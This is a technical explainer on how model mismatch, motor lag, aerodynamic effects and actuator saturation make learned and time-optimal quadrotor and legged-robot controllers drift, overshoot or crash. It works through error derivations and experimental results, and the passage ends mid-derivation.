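# Why learned and speed-optimised robot controllers fail outside normal conditions

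## What does a low-level controller do, and when has it failed?

A low-level controller is the robot software that turns a desired motion into commands for motors or joints, typically tens to thousands of times a second. Traditional controllers are model-based. Engineers measure the robot's mass, inertia and motor strength, write equations for how it responds to commands, derive a control rule from those equations and tune it in tests. A data-driven controller instead gets its behaviour, or its model of the robot, from simulated or recorded data.

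Data-driven controllers have flown racing drones faster than professional human pilots and kept four-legged robots walking on gravel and sand. Both these controllers and model-based controllers tuned for the shortest flight time have also overshot their targets, drifted into walls and crashed. These failures often start in off-nominal conditions, those the designers didn't assume or train for, such as a payload, wind, a damaged propeller or a faulty position estimate.

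### From a flight plan to motor speeds

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers in fixed mounts. It can push only along its own vertical axis, so to move sideways it has to tilt, and to tilt it has to spin some propellers faster than others. Control software usually breaks this job into a cascade of nested loops, in which each layer computes a target for the layer below:

1. A planner turns the task, for instance a series of gates to fly through, into a reference trajectory: the planned position, velocity and attitude (orientation in space) at every moment.
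2. A position controller compares the reference with the state estimate, which is the position, velocity and attitude computed from sensor readings. It works out the acceleration needed, and that acceleration fixes how far the drone must tilt and how hard it must push.
3. The result goes down the cascade as a total thrust and three body rates, the speeds at which the drone should rotate about its own axes.
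4. A rate controller compares the body rates with the gyroscope's readings and computes the torques that will bring the two together.
5. A last calculation divides thrust and torques among the propellers and converts each share into a motor speed, using the rule that thrust grows with the square of the speed.

The motors then need time to respond. In *End-to-end neural network based optimal quadcopter control*, Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2024) flew a Parrot Bebop drone whose motors took 0.06 seconds to cover about 63% of a commanded change in speed (the motors' time constant). Ferede and colleagues object to the cascade itself, because each layer has its own objective. If a gust pushes the drone off its plan, a different path to the goal may now be best, but the position controller keeps steering towards the old path.

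Two kinds of command flow through these layers. Feedback depends on the tracking error, the difference between the actual state x and the reference state at the same moment:

e = x − x_ref

Feedforward comes from the plan and a model of the robot, without any measurement of the error. A simple controller adds the two:

u = u_ff − K_p e − K_d ė

Here u is the command, u_ff the feedforward part, ė the rate at which the error is changing, and K_p and K_d are gains that set how strongly the controller reacts. Feedforward lets a drone lean into a turn before it has fallen behind, but an error in the model goes straight into the command. Feedback corrects the remaining error, but only after it has appeared and only as far as the motors have force to spare.

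### From a velocity command to joint torques

A walking robot often has no planned path for its body. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, describe a typical system for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. The operator sends forward, sideways and turning speeds to a policy, which is a function that maps what the robot observes to a command. Here the policy is a neural network. It takes in those three speeds, the body's motion and tilt, the angles and speeds of the joints, and its own previous output. It produces twelve joint positions, expressed as offsets from the normal standing pose. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained the policy at 50 commands a second and found that the robot moved better at 100.

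A proportional-derivative loop at each joint turns the target angle q* into a torque:

τ = k_p (q* − q) − k_d q̇

The gains on the Go1 were k_p = 20 and k_d = 0.5. In the usual units, a joint at rest 0.1 radians short of its target receives 2 newton-metres of torque. The loop produces no torque without an error, so a leg carrying weight settles a little short of its target, and the policy's targets have to allow for that.

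The jumping robot in *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) has the same two layers, but its policy, unlike the Go1's, does not receive the body's forward velocity, because the real robot cannot measure it directly. The Go1 estimates that velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements.

### Where learned components enter

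Researchers have put learned components into nearly every layer. One way to train them is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm runs a policy many times, scores each run with a reward, and adjusts the policy towards the commands that scored better. Most of this training happens in simulation, where a crash damages no hardware.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, trained quadrotor policies on more than 600 reference trajectories. The reward at each step fell with the weighted square of the tracking error, and a crash subtracted 500 points. Some policies output a desired velocity, which replaced only the outermost control loop and left a complete conventional control stack beneath it. Others output total thrust and body rates and kept only the rate controller. The rest commanded each propeller's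 thrust directly, with no controller below them.

Reinforcement learning can also replace only the bottom layer of the cascade. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that receives thrust and body-rate commands from the layer above and outputs four motor speeds. Its training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a model-based controller. At the top of the cascade, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) eliminated the reference trajectory entirely in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*. They rewarded their racing policy for progress through the gates, so that one network did the work of both planner and position controller.

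Ferede and colleagues trained a network to imitate optimal solutions, without rewards or trial and error. A numerical solver first computed 100,000 energy-optimal flights from random starting states to a hover, taking about eight seconds to compute each one. The network then learned to reproduce the solver's motor commands from the states along those flights. In flight, it computes each command in 0.002 seconds. It maps the state estimate directly to propeller speeds, replacing the planner, the position controller and the rate controller. The solver's flights are optimal only for the equations it uses, so any error in those equations also affects what the network learns.

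A controller with a learned dynamics model still chooses commands by a conventional method. Model predictive control uses a model of the robot to optimise the next short sequence of commands, applies the first, and repeats. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019) kept this method but replaced the model's physical equations with a neural network trained on three minutes of flight by the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor. At the faster of their two settings, the computer simulated 5,000 random candidate commands over the next 240 milliseconds and picked the one with the least predicted tilt and rotation, repeating this every 20 milliseconds. The command went directly to the motors, replacing the attitude and rate loops that normally run on board at 500 Hz. The drone hovered for up to six seconds.

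### Tracking error, overshoot and loss of the robot

Reports of controller "failure" often mix several different problems. A larger tracking error means only that the robot is further from its reference. Overshoot means the robot goes past a target value before it settles or turns back. Leaving the operating envelope, the set of states in which the software can still keep the robot safe, is much more serious. Obstacles, actuator limits and stability set the envelope's boundary.

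A large tracking error does not always lead to a crash. In 2022 Kaufmann and colleagues tested their policies in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics than the training simulator and an added control delay of 20 milliseconds. On the fastest trajectory, which peaked at about 14 metres per second, the ten policies that commanded velocity strayed from the reference by 1.77 metres on average, but none crashed. The ten that commanded each propeller were only 11 to 18 centimetres off in hover and on the gentler trajectories, but at least one of them crashed on each of the four most aggressive trajectories. The simulated drone flew in open air, and an error of 1.77 metres would have caused a collision if a gate or a wall had been on the route.

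Song and colleagues ran a model-based controller with no learned components. It tracked a time-optimal trajectory, which uses all the available motor power all the time. They explain that even a slight deviation from such a trajectory can cause a crash, because little or no thrust remains to correct it. Their real racing drone crashed immediately after launch because effects missing from the model pushed it off the trajectory while it was already at full thrust.

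Overshoot lies between these cases. Ferede and colleagues used their network to fly the Bebop around a 3-by-4-metre rectangle, with the target switching to the next corner every four seconds. In simulation the drone reached each corner without overshooting, but in the real flight it lost too much height on the forward leg, picked up speed and flew past the waypoint. It still completed its ten laps, though the same overshoot in a narrow corridor could have ended the flight.

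A controller may also fail while keeping the error it minimises small. Lambert and colleagues' drone could hold its attitude well and still hit a wall, because its controller had no measurement of position and its objective did not include one. Lambert and colleagues note that a Crazyflie with its standard controllers also drifts into failure within about the same time unless it gets position information from outside, so the learned model was not the cause.

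More recently, *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reported average tracking error separately from success rate, and counted a flight as failed once the drone was more than 5 metres from its reference. As the simulated gusts increased to 5 metres per second, three controllers' errors grew, but they still completed every flight. The 5-metre limit is generous, at about thirty times the length of the simulated drone's arm. In a separate test of control delay, users can choose the limit, and the paper suggests 0.5 metres for very small vehicles and 2 to 5 metres for full-size ones. A controller's failure rate therefore depends partly on the limit the experimenter chooses.

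A policy without a reference trajectory has no x_ref and therefore no tracking error, so experimenters count missed gates, collisions or falls instead. Song and colleagues' racing policy, for example, had a success rate of 85% on the real drone. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports how often a simulated quadrotor touched the ground after starting in a random state. It did so in 4% of 100 runs with the learned policy and 71% with a linear model predictive controller. The test favoured the policy because many of the starts involved extreme tilts, where a linear model describes a quadrotor poorly. No controller could have recovered from some of the other starts, such as upside down and descending at full speed.

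Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their walking Go1 three times, harder each time, and it stumbled without falling. Three kicks to one robot are weak evidence of robustness. Even with many trials, a success rate does not show where or why a robot failed, and two policies with the same rate may differ greatly in how much disturbance they can take, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

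### Test conditions, and the gap between simulation and reality

Researchers now test quadrotors under a fairly standard set of abnormal conditions. The 2025 test suite by Zhang and colleagues contains gusty wind, steady outside forces and torques, an off-centre payload that attaches or drops off in flight, propellers that deliver more or less thrust than expected, control delay, and wrong values for mass, inertia and other parameters in the controller's model. It does not simulate the complete loss of a motor. In tests on real drones, experimenters have hung weights on one side, switched on fans and disabled motors. Some changes are unplanned. The motor signals that Lambert and colleagues' Crazyflie needed to hover steadily shifted by more than 10% after a collision. Tests of legged robots usually add pushes, slippery or loose ground, slopes and uneven terrain.

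Even without any of these, a policy trained in a simulator meets unfamiliar conditions as soon as it runs on hardware, a step called simulation-to-reality transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well one policy does in each. If J is the expected total reward of a policy π, the performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A policy may transfer well across a large reality gap if its success does not depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong. Training can also favour a policy that scores well by exploiting an error in the simulator and then performs poorly on the robot. Many of the differences between simulator and robot are hard to find beforehand. For instance, motor electronics often contain filters and rate limits that manufacturers give no access to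 and general-purpose simulators leave out.

Domain randomisation is the most common response. Researchers randomly vary the physical parameters, noise and disturbances in the simulation during training, so that the policy has to find commands that work across the whole range. Kaufmann and colleagues varied mass and inertia by up to 30% either way and air drag between zero and twice its nominal value. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1, scaled the masses of the robot's parts by factors from 0.8 to 1.3, and gave the simulated robot a sudden shove every 10 to 15 seconds. Randomising this broadly can reduce performance, as it did in the 2022 benchmark, where the policies that commanded single propellers learned more slowly and ended up substantially worse than without it. The survey *World Models* (2026) also observes that randomisation changes the parameters inside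 a physics engine whose basic assumptions may themselves be wrong. Wider ranges would not correct such an error. Ferede and colleagues tentatively traced the Bebop's dive and overshoot to an error of this kind, a pitching moment that their equations could not capture. Other values for mass or drag would probably not have reproduced it.

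## How does an error in the dynamics model turn into a departure from the reference?

A controller built on a model computes commands for the robot which that model describes. The real robot responds a little differently, and the difference acts on it like an unexpected push. Let u be the acceleration that the model predicts for a given command, and a the acceleration that the robot really has:

a = u + d

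The term d is the model mismatch, expressed as an acceleration. It can change with speed, tilt, battery charge and the command itself.

### What feedback removes and what it leaves

Take the simple controller from the previous section and use the reference acceleration a_ref as its feedforward part, so that u = a_ref − K_p e − K_d ė. The tracking error e then accelerates at ë = a − a_ref. Putting these equations together gives

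ë + K_d ė + K_p e = d

The feedforward term has cancelled out, and only the mismatch drives the error. If d is zero and both gains are positive, any initial error dies away. If d is constant, the robot settles at

e = d / K_p

Without feedback, a constant acceleration mismatch d would carry the robot ½dt² from its path after time t. For a mismatch of 1 m/s², that is half a metre after one second and two metres after two. Feedback with a position gain of 10 per second squared holds the error at 0.1 metres but does not remove it while the mismatch lasts.

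Rapidly changing mismatches matter less. If d swings back and forth at angular frequency ω, the amplitude of the error is

|e| = |d| / √((K_p − ω²)² + (K_d ω)²)

With K_p = 10 and K_d = 6, a steady mismatch of 1 m/s² produces a position error of 10 centimetres. If the mismatch oscillates once per second, the error is about 2 centimetres, and at five times per second it is 1 millimetre. A wrong value for the mass therefore pushes a drone much further off its path than a vibration of the same strength.

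Engineers can raise K_p to shrink the remaining error, up to a limit set by sensor noise and delay. They can also add an integral term, −K_i ∫e dt, which keeps growing until it supplies the missing force. Differentiating the new error equation once gives

e‴ + K_d ë + K_p ė + K_i e = ḋ

A constant mismatch now leaves no error, but a changing one does. The integral takes time to build up, so a short, hard manoeuvre may end before the integral has compensated for the mismatch. Raising K_i makes the integral build faster, but the loop becomes unstable once K_i exceeds K_p times K_d.

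### A drone with 90% of its commanded thrust

Suppose the propellers deliver only 90% of the thrust that the controller commands, and the controller has no integral term. Let T be the thrust per kilogram that the reference trajectory requires, which is g (9.81 m/s²) in hover. Once the drone has settled, the thrust it actually gets must equal T:

0.9 (T − K_p e) = T

e = −(1/0.9 − 1) T / K_p ≈ −0.11 T / K_p

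With a position gain of 10 per second squared, the drone hovers about 0.11 metres low. In a manoeuvre that needs thrust of three times the drone's weight, it settles about 0.33 metres low. The model error is 10% in both cases, but the position error triples because the missing thrust is a fixed share of a larger total. The loss of thrust also weakens the feedback, since the rotors deliver only 90% of each correction.

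The drone's error reaches 0.33 metres only if the manoeuvre lasts long enough. With K_d = 6 per second, the drone moves about half of the way to that error in half a second and 85% of the way in one second. An upward pull with thrust at three times the drone's weight would add almost 20 metres per second to its speed in that second, so most real pulls end sooner. In a banked turn, part of the missing thrust is horizontal, so the drone drifts to the outside of the reference path as well as below it.

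Larger thrust errors can be far more damaging. *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control* (Sun, Romero and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of model-based controller on fast trajectories. One computes its commands directly from the reference trajectory and the model. *Adaptive Neural Network Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking Controller Tolerant to Propeller Damage* (Villanueva Aguado, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) reports that this controller's position error rose from 8.5 to 100.4 centimetres when the thrust coefficient was 30% lower. For a 30% loss at a gain of 10, the formula above would give an error of 42 centimetres in hover and more than a metre when thrust is three times the drone's weight.

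### Thrust, batteries and payload

Small drones are particularly prone to thrust errors. In *NanoBench*, Ullah and Baca (2026) recorded 172 flights of a Crazyflie 2.1, a current version of the quadrotor that Lambert and colleagues used. They gave several models the drone's starting state and the motor commands that followed, and compared each model's prediction for the next half second with the real flight. The models received no feedback to correct their predictions. A physical model with a quadratic thrust curve was off by 0.3 millimetres after 10 milliseconds and by 636 millimetres after 500. Predicting that the drone would stay where it was gave an error of only 287 millimetres.

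The thrust error in Ullah and Baca's model seems to have been large, although they attribute the growth in prediction error to small thrust errors that add up over time. The predicted velocity was wrong by 0.051 metres per second after 10 milliseconds and by 2.57 after 500, and both figures correspond to an acceleration error of about 5 m/s², half of gravity. Under ½dt², an error of that size produces a position error of 0.64 metres in half a second, almost exactly what they measured. The model also left out torques, but its attitude was still only about 8 degrees off at the end, so thrust was probably the main problem. A controller with a position gain of 10 would turn this mismatch into a steady position error of about half a metre.

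The Crazyflie's battery is one source of such errors. Its single cell feeds the motors without a voltage regulator, so the same command produces less thrust as the cell drains. In Ullah and Baca's hover tests, the voltage fell from about 4.2 to 3.1 volts in around two minutes. Many simulators still use fixed thrust coefficients. When Ullah and Baca compared two conventional controllers on the real drone, they used only flights whose starting voltages were within 0.05 volts of each other. Even so, the two controllers had position errors of 0.28 and 0.29 metres at speeds up to 1 metre per second.

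Lambert and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2019. Their Crazyflie's motion became clearly biased when its battery was below 3.65 volts and they sent more than 100 commands a second. Adding the battery voltage to their learned model's inputs changed its prediction error by less than 1%. They suspect that the other inputs, which included the last four states and motor commands, already reflected the battery's state. A learned model can thus account for some effects that nobody wrote into it, if its training flights contained them. But their model could not keep up with every change in the hardware. Sensor noise rose over the drone's life, and after a series of collisions the drone no longer took off cleanly.

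A payload has the same effect as a loss of thrust. If a drone weighs 11% more than its model specifies, a given thrust accelerates it 10% less, and the drone in the example again hovers 0.11 metres low. Ullah and Baca's Crazyflie weighed 27 grams as sold and 40.85 grams with its tracking markers and charging deck. If they had left the mass at 27 grams in a controller with a gain of 10 and no integral term, the drone would have hovered half a metre low.

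An off-centre payload also produces a moment, a turning force that tilts the drone. If the attitude controller, which is the innermost loop, doesn't fully remove the tilt, the thrust points slightly sideways. A remaining tilt of 5 degrees gives a sideways acceleration of 0.86 m/s² and, at the same position gain, a sideways position error of 9 centimetres.

### Drag and airflow at speed

At high speed, aerodynamic effects become the main source of error in the dynamics model. The usual rule that thrust is proportional to the square of propeller speed works well on a test stand and near hover. But it ignores the air that flows into the propellers as the drone moves, which changes their lift and causes most of the drag.

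In *NeuroBEM*, Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) measured how much this rule leaves out. They flew a 752-gram quadrotor 96 times in a large motion-capture hall, at up to 65 kilometres per hour, and compared the measured forces with the predictions of several models. One model used blade-element momentum theory, which divides each propeller blade into thin slices, computes the lift and drag of each slice from the air speed at that point, and adds them up. The theory calculates the speed of the air that the propeller pushes downwards from a second equation, for that air's momentum. It treats each propeller on its own, so it misses the effect of one propeller's wake on another or on the frame.

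Bauersfeld and colleagues added a residual model, a learned correction to the physical model, to cover these effects. Their neural network used the last 50 milliseconds of motion and motor speeds to predict the forces and torques that the physical model missed. This history is necessary because the airflow around the drone depends on its recent motion, and the drone has no sensor to measure that airflow.

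The simple thrust rule was wrong by an average of 1.49 newtons along each axis on flights that the models had not been fitted to. Blade-element theory reduced this error to 0.98 newtons, and adding the network reduced it to 0.34. For a drone of this mass, those force errors produce acceleration errors of about 2.0, 1.3 and 0.45 m/s². If these were steady, a controller with a position gain of 10 would leave the drone 20, 13 and 4.5 centimetres from the reference along each axis.

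Bauersfeld and colleagues then built a simulator around each model, flew it with the same controller as the real drone, and measured how far the simulated path departed from the real one. They also trained some models a second time on data from speeds below 5 metres per second only. Four of their twelve trajectories show the pattern (errors in metres):

| Trajectory | Mean / peak speed (m/s) | Simple thrust rule | Blade-element theory | Blade-element theory + network | Same, slow data only | Network alone | Same, slow data only |
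|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-of-eight, slow | 1.7 / 3.5 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Race track | 7.6 / 13.1 | 0.414 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.283 | 0.257 |
| Figure-of-eight, fast | 12.0 / 19.8 | 0.762 | 0.549 | 0.286 | 0.371 | 0.782 | 0.469 |
| Ellipse | 15.0 / 19.2 | 0.855 | 0.369 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.347 | 0.605 |

The choice of model hardly matters at low speed. But at 15 metres per second, the simulator with the simple rule was 0.86 metres away from the real flight, 14 times as far as on the slow figure-of-eight. These are differences between simulation and reality, not tracking errors, but they affect any policy trained in such a simulator.

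Sun and colleagues measured how model errors affect tracking in real flights at up to 20 metres per second. They added a drag model and an inner control loop based on incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which measures the drone's acceleration and adjusts the motor commands to correct any shortfall. Together these cut the tracking error of both their controllers by more than 78%. The inner loop works without identifying the cause of a mismatch because it responds to the missing acceleration.

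Later models still combine physics with learning. *HDVIO2.0* (2025) describes a learned dynamics model that predicted forces on the NeuroBEM flights more accurately than blade-element theory. In *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), a small network added to a basic model cut the error in predicted acceleration by 71% on test trajectories. That result comes from a simulation in which drag followed a single simple formula, and the wakes of real propellers are much harder to learn. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) is more cautious, keeping the blade-element equations and using free-flight data only to fit their lift and drag coefficients. It fits them to forces alone, because computing torques would require the drone's angular acceleration, which is hard to measure reliably.

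### Motor lag

Engineers usually model a motor as a first-order lag, in which its speed Ω approaches the commanded speed at a rate proportional to the remaining gap:

Ω̇ = (Ω_cmd − Ω) / τ

The Bebop's motors have a time constant of τ = 0.06 seconds, so they reproduce 94% of the amplitude of a command that oscillates once a second, but only 47% at five times a second. The lag therefore matters most in aggressive flight, where commands change quickly.

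In *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019), Li, Öztürk and colleagues compared two networks, one trained to favour speed over saving power more strongly than the other. Both learned from optimal flights computed without motor lag. On a real Bebop quadrotor, the faster network reached its targets in about 1.9 seconds but strayed 0.15 to 0.28 metres from its simulated path. The slower one took 2.1 to 2.4 seconds and strayed 0.09 to 0.13 metres. Li and colleagues attribute the faster network's larger deviation to rotor inertia, which kept the rotors from following its large, rapid changes in command.

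A more recent simulation supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Quad-LCD*, Srikanthan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning policy without motor noise and counted a run as a crash if the drone strayed more than 1.5 metres from its reference. The policy crashed in 47% of runs without motor noise and in every run with it. In its best run, the maximum error was 38 centimetres, but this rose to more than 1.5 metres when the simulator included motor delay and noise. Because the policy failed in almost half of its runs even under the conditions it was trained for, it is a poor example of learned control in general, and the result mainly shows that this particular policy had little margin for error.

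### How a trained policy carries its training model

The controllers in the derivation use an explicit model, so an engineer who weighs the drone can enter the new mass. A trained policy usually has no separate parameter for mass. Training adjusts thousands of network weights until the commands work well on the simulated robot, so the weights depend jointly on that robot's mass, thrust and motor lag. If the real propellers produce 10% less thrust than the simulated ones, the policy still outputs the motor speeds that produced the right thrust in simulation.

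The derivation still applies near a hover point. For small deviations, a policy without memory behaves approximately like a constant command plus a correction proportional to the deviation:

π(x) ≈ u₀ − K (x − x₀)

Here u₀ is the command that held the simulated drone at x₀, and the matrix K contains the policy's effective gains. On a drone with less thrust than the simulated one, u₀ is too small, and the drone sinks until the correction supplies the missing thrust. The network has no integral term unless its inputs include something that accumulates past errors. To remove the remaining height error, engineers have to retrain the policy or give it an input that depends on the mismatch.

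A predictive controller tends to select commands whose results its model predicts too favourably, just as training can exploit a simulator's errors. Ullah and Baca saw signs of this with a controller that sampled 128 candidate command sequences on a learned model of the Crazyflie drone. The simulated drone was more than half a metre from its reference 75% of the time. The evidence is limited, because they had not tuned the controller and tested it only in simulation. Their networks that imitated the drone's standard controller did better, with a position error of 0.15 to 0.18 metres in the learned simulator, compared with 0.29 metres for the standard controller on the real drone, but this probably reflects an easier simulator more than better control.

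### The Delft experiments with direct motor commands

Two studies at Delft University of Technology, both from 2023 in their first versions, show what happens when no conventional controller stands between a network and the motors. In the first, Ferede and colleagues investigated why their Bebop dived and overshot on the forward leg of its rectangle. They computed the moment that was really acting on the drone from its gyroscope readings,

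M_measured = I Ω̇ + Ω × I Ω

where I is the drone's moment of inertia and Ω its rotation rate, and subtracted the moment in their model. The pitch moment showed a large, slowly changing difference, mostly in the direction that tips the nose down. The error derivation shows why a slow mismatch of this kind is so harmful.

They then trained a new network that also took the difference as an input. For this, they computed another 100,000 optimal flights, each with a constant external moment chosen at random, of up to 0.04 newton-metres in roll and pitch and 0.01 in yaw. The network learned the best motor commands for each combination of state and moment. In flight, the onboard computer continuously estimated the moment error and passed it to the network.

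This greatly reduced the overshoot and removed the sideways shift of the path, though some overshoot remained at the second waypoint. The flights still took more time and energy than in simulation. The correction works only for errors that change slowly, because the moment was constant in the training flights and the filter that smooths the gyroscope readings slightly delays the estimate.

Ferede and colleagues also hung a weight on the left side of the drone, which added a roll moment of 0.06 newton-metres. An adaptive network trained to fly continuously through waypoints completed four laps with the weight, but more slowly than without it. A conventional controller, which followed a precomputed trajectory and could not change its route as the network could, crashed at a lower speed than it had without the weight.

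In the second study, *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train one policy to command motor speeds directly and another to command thrust and body rates, which an INDI inner loop then carried out. To guard the direct policy against model mismatch, they added small networks, fitted to flight data, to the simulator's thrust and moment equations, and gave the policy the thrust and moment errors that remained in flight as inputs.

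Each policy flew six laps through four gates, five times on the real drone:

| Policy | Simulation | Real flights, average | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct motor commands | 15.75 s | 17.35 s | 10% |
| Thrust and body rates, with inner loop | 17.14 s | 17.40 s | 1.5% |

The direct policy's lead of 1.39 seconds in simulation shrank to 0.05 seconds in reality. The mismatch slowed the drone, but every flight finished. Ferede and colleagues suspect the motors, whose measured speeds departed from the first-order lag in the simulator. Their two corrections did not cover this, since both dealt with thrust and moments. The corrections would not have fixed a wrong value for the motors' speed limits either.

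The other policy transferred better because its inner loop compares the commanded rates with the measured ones hundreds of times a second and corrects the difference, so much of the mismatch never reaches the policy. But the inner loop needs spare motor power to make these corrections, so Ferede and colleagues had to restrict the thrust and body rates that the policy could command.

### Errors that grow outside the training data

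In the cases so far, the error has grown in proportion to the mismatch. With a learned policy it can grow faster, because training determines the policy's behaviour only in states similar to those in the data. A wrong command takes the robot to a state slightly less like the training data, where the next command is likely to be worse and to take it further away.

A simple model shows when this runs out of control. Let e_t be the robot's distance from its reference at step t. Suppose feedback shrinks that distance to a fraction ρ at each step, while the policy's own mistakes add a small amount ε plus a part that grows with distance, L·e_t:

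e_{t+1} = (ρ + L) e_t + ε

If ρ is 0.9, ε is 1 centimetre and the policy is equally accurate everywhere, L is zero and the error settles at 10 centimetres. If L is 0.05, it settles at 20 centimetres. If L is 0.12, ρ + L exceeds 1 and the error grows by at least 2% per step, which doubles it in about a third of a second at 100 commands a second. A policy can therefore perform well in every test that stays close to its training data and still be unstable a short distance beyond it.

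Abnormal conditions can push a robot outside its training data even when the policy makes no errors. Villanueva Aguado and colleagues point out that damaged propellers have to spin faster to carry the same weight. A network that takes motor speeds as inputs then receives values outside its training range, even in ordinary flight.

NeuroBEM offers the best measurements of how learned functions behave outside their training data, although it tested models of the drone, not policies. When trained only on speeds below 5 metres per second, the network without any physics predicted forces across the full range of flights with an error of 1.19 newtons, compared with 0.44 when trained on all speeds. The combined model's error rose much less, from 0.34 to 0.55 newtons. The polynomial model did worst, with its error rising from 0.61 to 4.01 newtons. Polynomials can grow very quickly outside the range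 of their data. In the simulator, a drone using the polynomial model trained on the slower flights crashed on 11 of the 12 trajectories.

The pure network's simulated flights were less consistent. Training on slow data alone made it much worse on the fast ellipse but better on the fast figure-of-eight, as the table of trajectories shows. The version trained on all speeds crashed on one trajectory that the slow-data version completed. The controller in the loop corrects part of any force error, so a worse model doesn't always produce a worse path. Flying outside the training data makes large errors more likely, but not certain. Ferede and colleagues found that an adaptive network could fly through a waypoint 1 metre higher than the others, although its training had covered height differences of only half a metre.

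A fixed linear controller does not have this weakness. Its gains are the same 3 metres from the reference as 3 centimetres from it, so twice the error always produces twice the correction, and an engineer can work out in advance what it will command in any state. The drone's response is harder to predict, as the linear predictive controller's many failures in the 2017 recovery test showed. A large enough error will also make a linear controller command more thrust than the motors can deliver.

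## Why does operating near the actuator limits leave so little room to recover?

A motor at full speed cannot respond to a command for more thrust, a condition called actuator saturation. Control authority is the force or torque still available to correct an error, and a saturated motor has none left in the direction of its limit.

Adding the limits u_min and u_max to the simple controller gives

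u = min(u_max, max(u_min, a_ref − K_p e − K_d ė))

Suppose the reference already requires full acceleration, so that a_ref = u_max, and the drone accelerates less than its model predicts. The drone falls behind and the feedback terms raise the command, but the limit cuts off everything they add. The error equation shrinks to

ë = d

This is the equation of a drone without feedback, so a constant mismatch again produces an error of ½dt², however high the gains are. Song and colleagues' racing drone was in this situation when it crashed just after launch. Feedback can still correct errors in the opposite direction, because a drone at full thrust can always reduce its thrust.

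An integral term also keeps growing while the motors are saturated, and once the drone has caught up, the accumulated excess drives it past its reference. Control engineers call this windup and usually cap the integral to limit it.

### Thrust and turning compete for the same motors

A quadrotor lifts and turns itself with the same four motors. Its roll torque is proportional to

T₁ + T₂ − T₃ − T₄

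where T₁ and T₂ are the thrusts of the rotors on one side and T₃ and T₄ those on the other. With all four at maximum the sum is zero, and the drone can roll only by slowing the rotors on one side. If two rotors give up 20% of their thrust, the drone loses 10% of its total. Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, criticise earlier planners for limiting only total thrust and rotation rates, which ignores this coupling.

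Flight software therefore needs a rule for commands that the motors cannot all carry out. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) describes the rule on the Crazyflie Brushless, a 38-gram quadrotor. If any motor's command exceeds the maximum, the software subtracts the largest excess from all four. Commands of 115, 95, 95 and 75% of full power become 100, 80, 80 and 60%. This preserves the differences between the motors, which rotate the drone, but lowers the average from 95 to 80%. The drone roughly keeps its attitude control but loses thrust, so it sinks or drifts wide in a turn. The torque that rotates it also changes slightly, because thrust is not proportional to motor power.

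### Why the fastest flight runs at the limits

The simplest minimum-time problem is to move a point mass a distance D from rest to rest, with an acceleration of at most A in either direction. The fastest solution accelerates fully to the midpoint and then brakes fully, which takes

T = 2√(D/A)

A robot that can accelerate and brake at up to 10 m/s² needs at least two seconds to move 10 metres in a straight line from rest to rest, with a top speed of 10 metres per second. If the plan uses only 8 m/s², a fifth of the acceleration stays in reserve and the move takes 2.24 seconds, which is 12% longer.

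Optimal control theory shows why the solution never uses a moderate acceleration. Let p_x and p_v measure how much a small change in position or velocity would change the time still needed. At each moment, the best acceleration a minimises

H = 1 + p_x v + p_v a

H is linear in a, so full braking minimises it when p_v is positive and full acceleration minimises it when p_v is negative. Under the theory, p_x is constant and p_v changes at the constant rate −p_x, so p_v crosses zero at most once and the command switches at most once. Engineers call p_v the switching function, and they call a command that jumps between its extremes "bang-bang".

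A quadrotor must also rotate to change the direction of its thrust, which complicates the solution. *Time-Optimal Planning for Long-Range Quadrotor Flights* (2024) treats total thrust and body rates as the commands. It concludes that the optimal thrust is always at its minimum or maximum, but that the body rates can also take intermediate values while their switching function stays at zero.

Many conventional planners avoid the limits by using polynomial trajectories. Foehn and colleagues explain that these curves are too smooth to contain abrupt switches, so they usually reach a motor limit only for an instant. In 2019 flights by Li and colleagues, a conventional controller following polynomial trajectories had an average error of 0.06 to 0.07 metres, less than half that of their faster network, but took 10 to 34% longer to reach the targets. This error comparison somewhat favours the conventional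 controller, because feedback held it to its reference, while the network's error was its distance from a simulated flight that it was not trying to follow.

### Braking with less force than planned

The second half of the 10-metre flight shows what happens when the plan overstates the available force. The drone is moving at 10 metres per second, 5 metres from its target, and the controller plans to brake at 10 m/s². That would stop the drone exactly at the target, since v²/2a = 100/20 = 5 metres. But the motors deliver only 9 m/s². The speed at the target is then

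v = √(100 − 2 × 9 × 5) = √10 ≈ 3.2 m/s

and the drone stops after 100/18 ≈ 5.56 metres, 0.56 metres too far. Feedback detects the error early in the manoeuvre but cannot increase the braking.

In general, a drone that starts braking at speed v₀ reaches the target with a speed of

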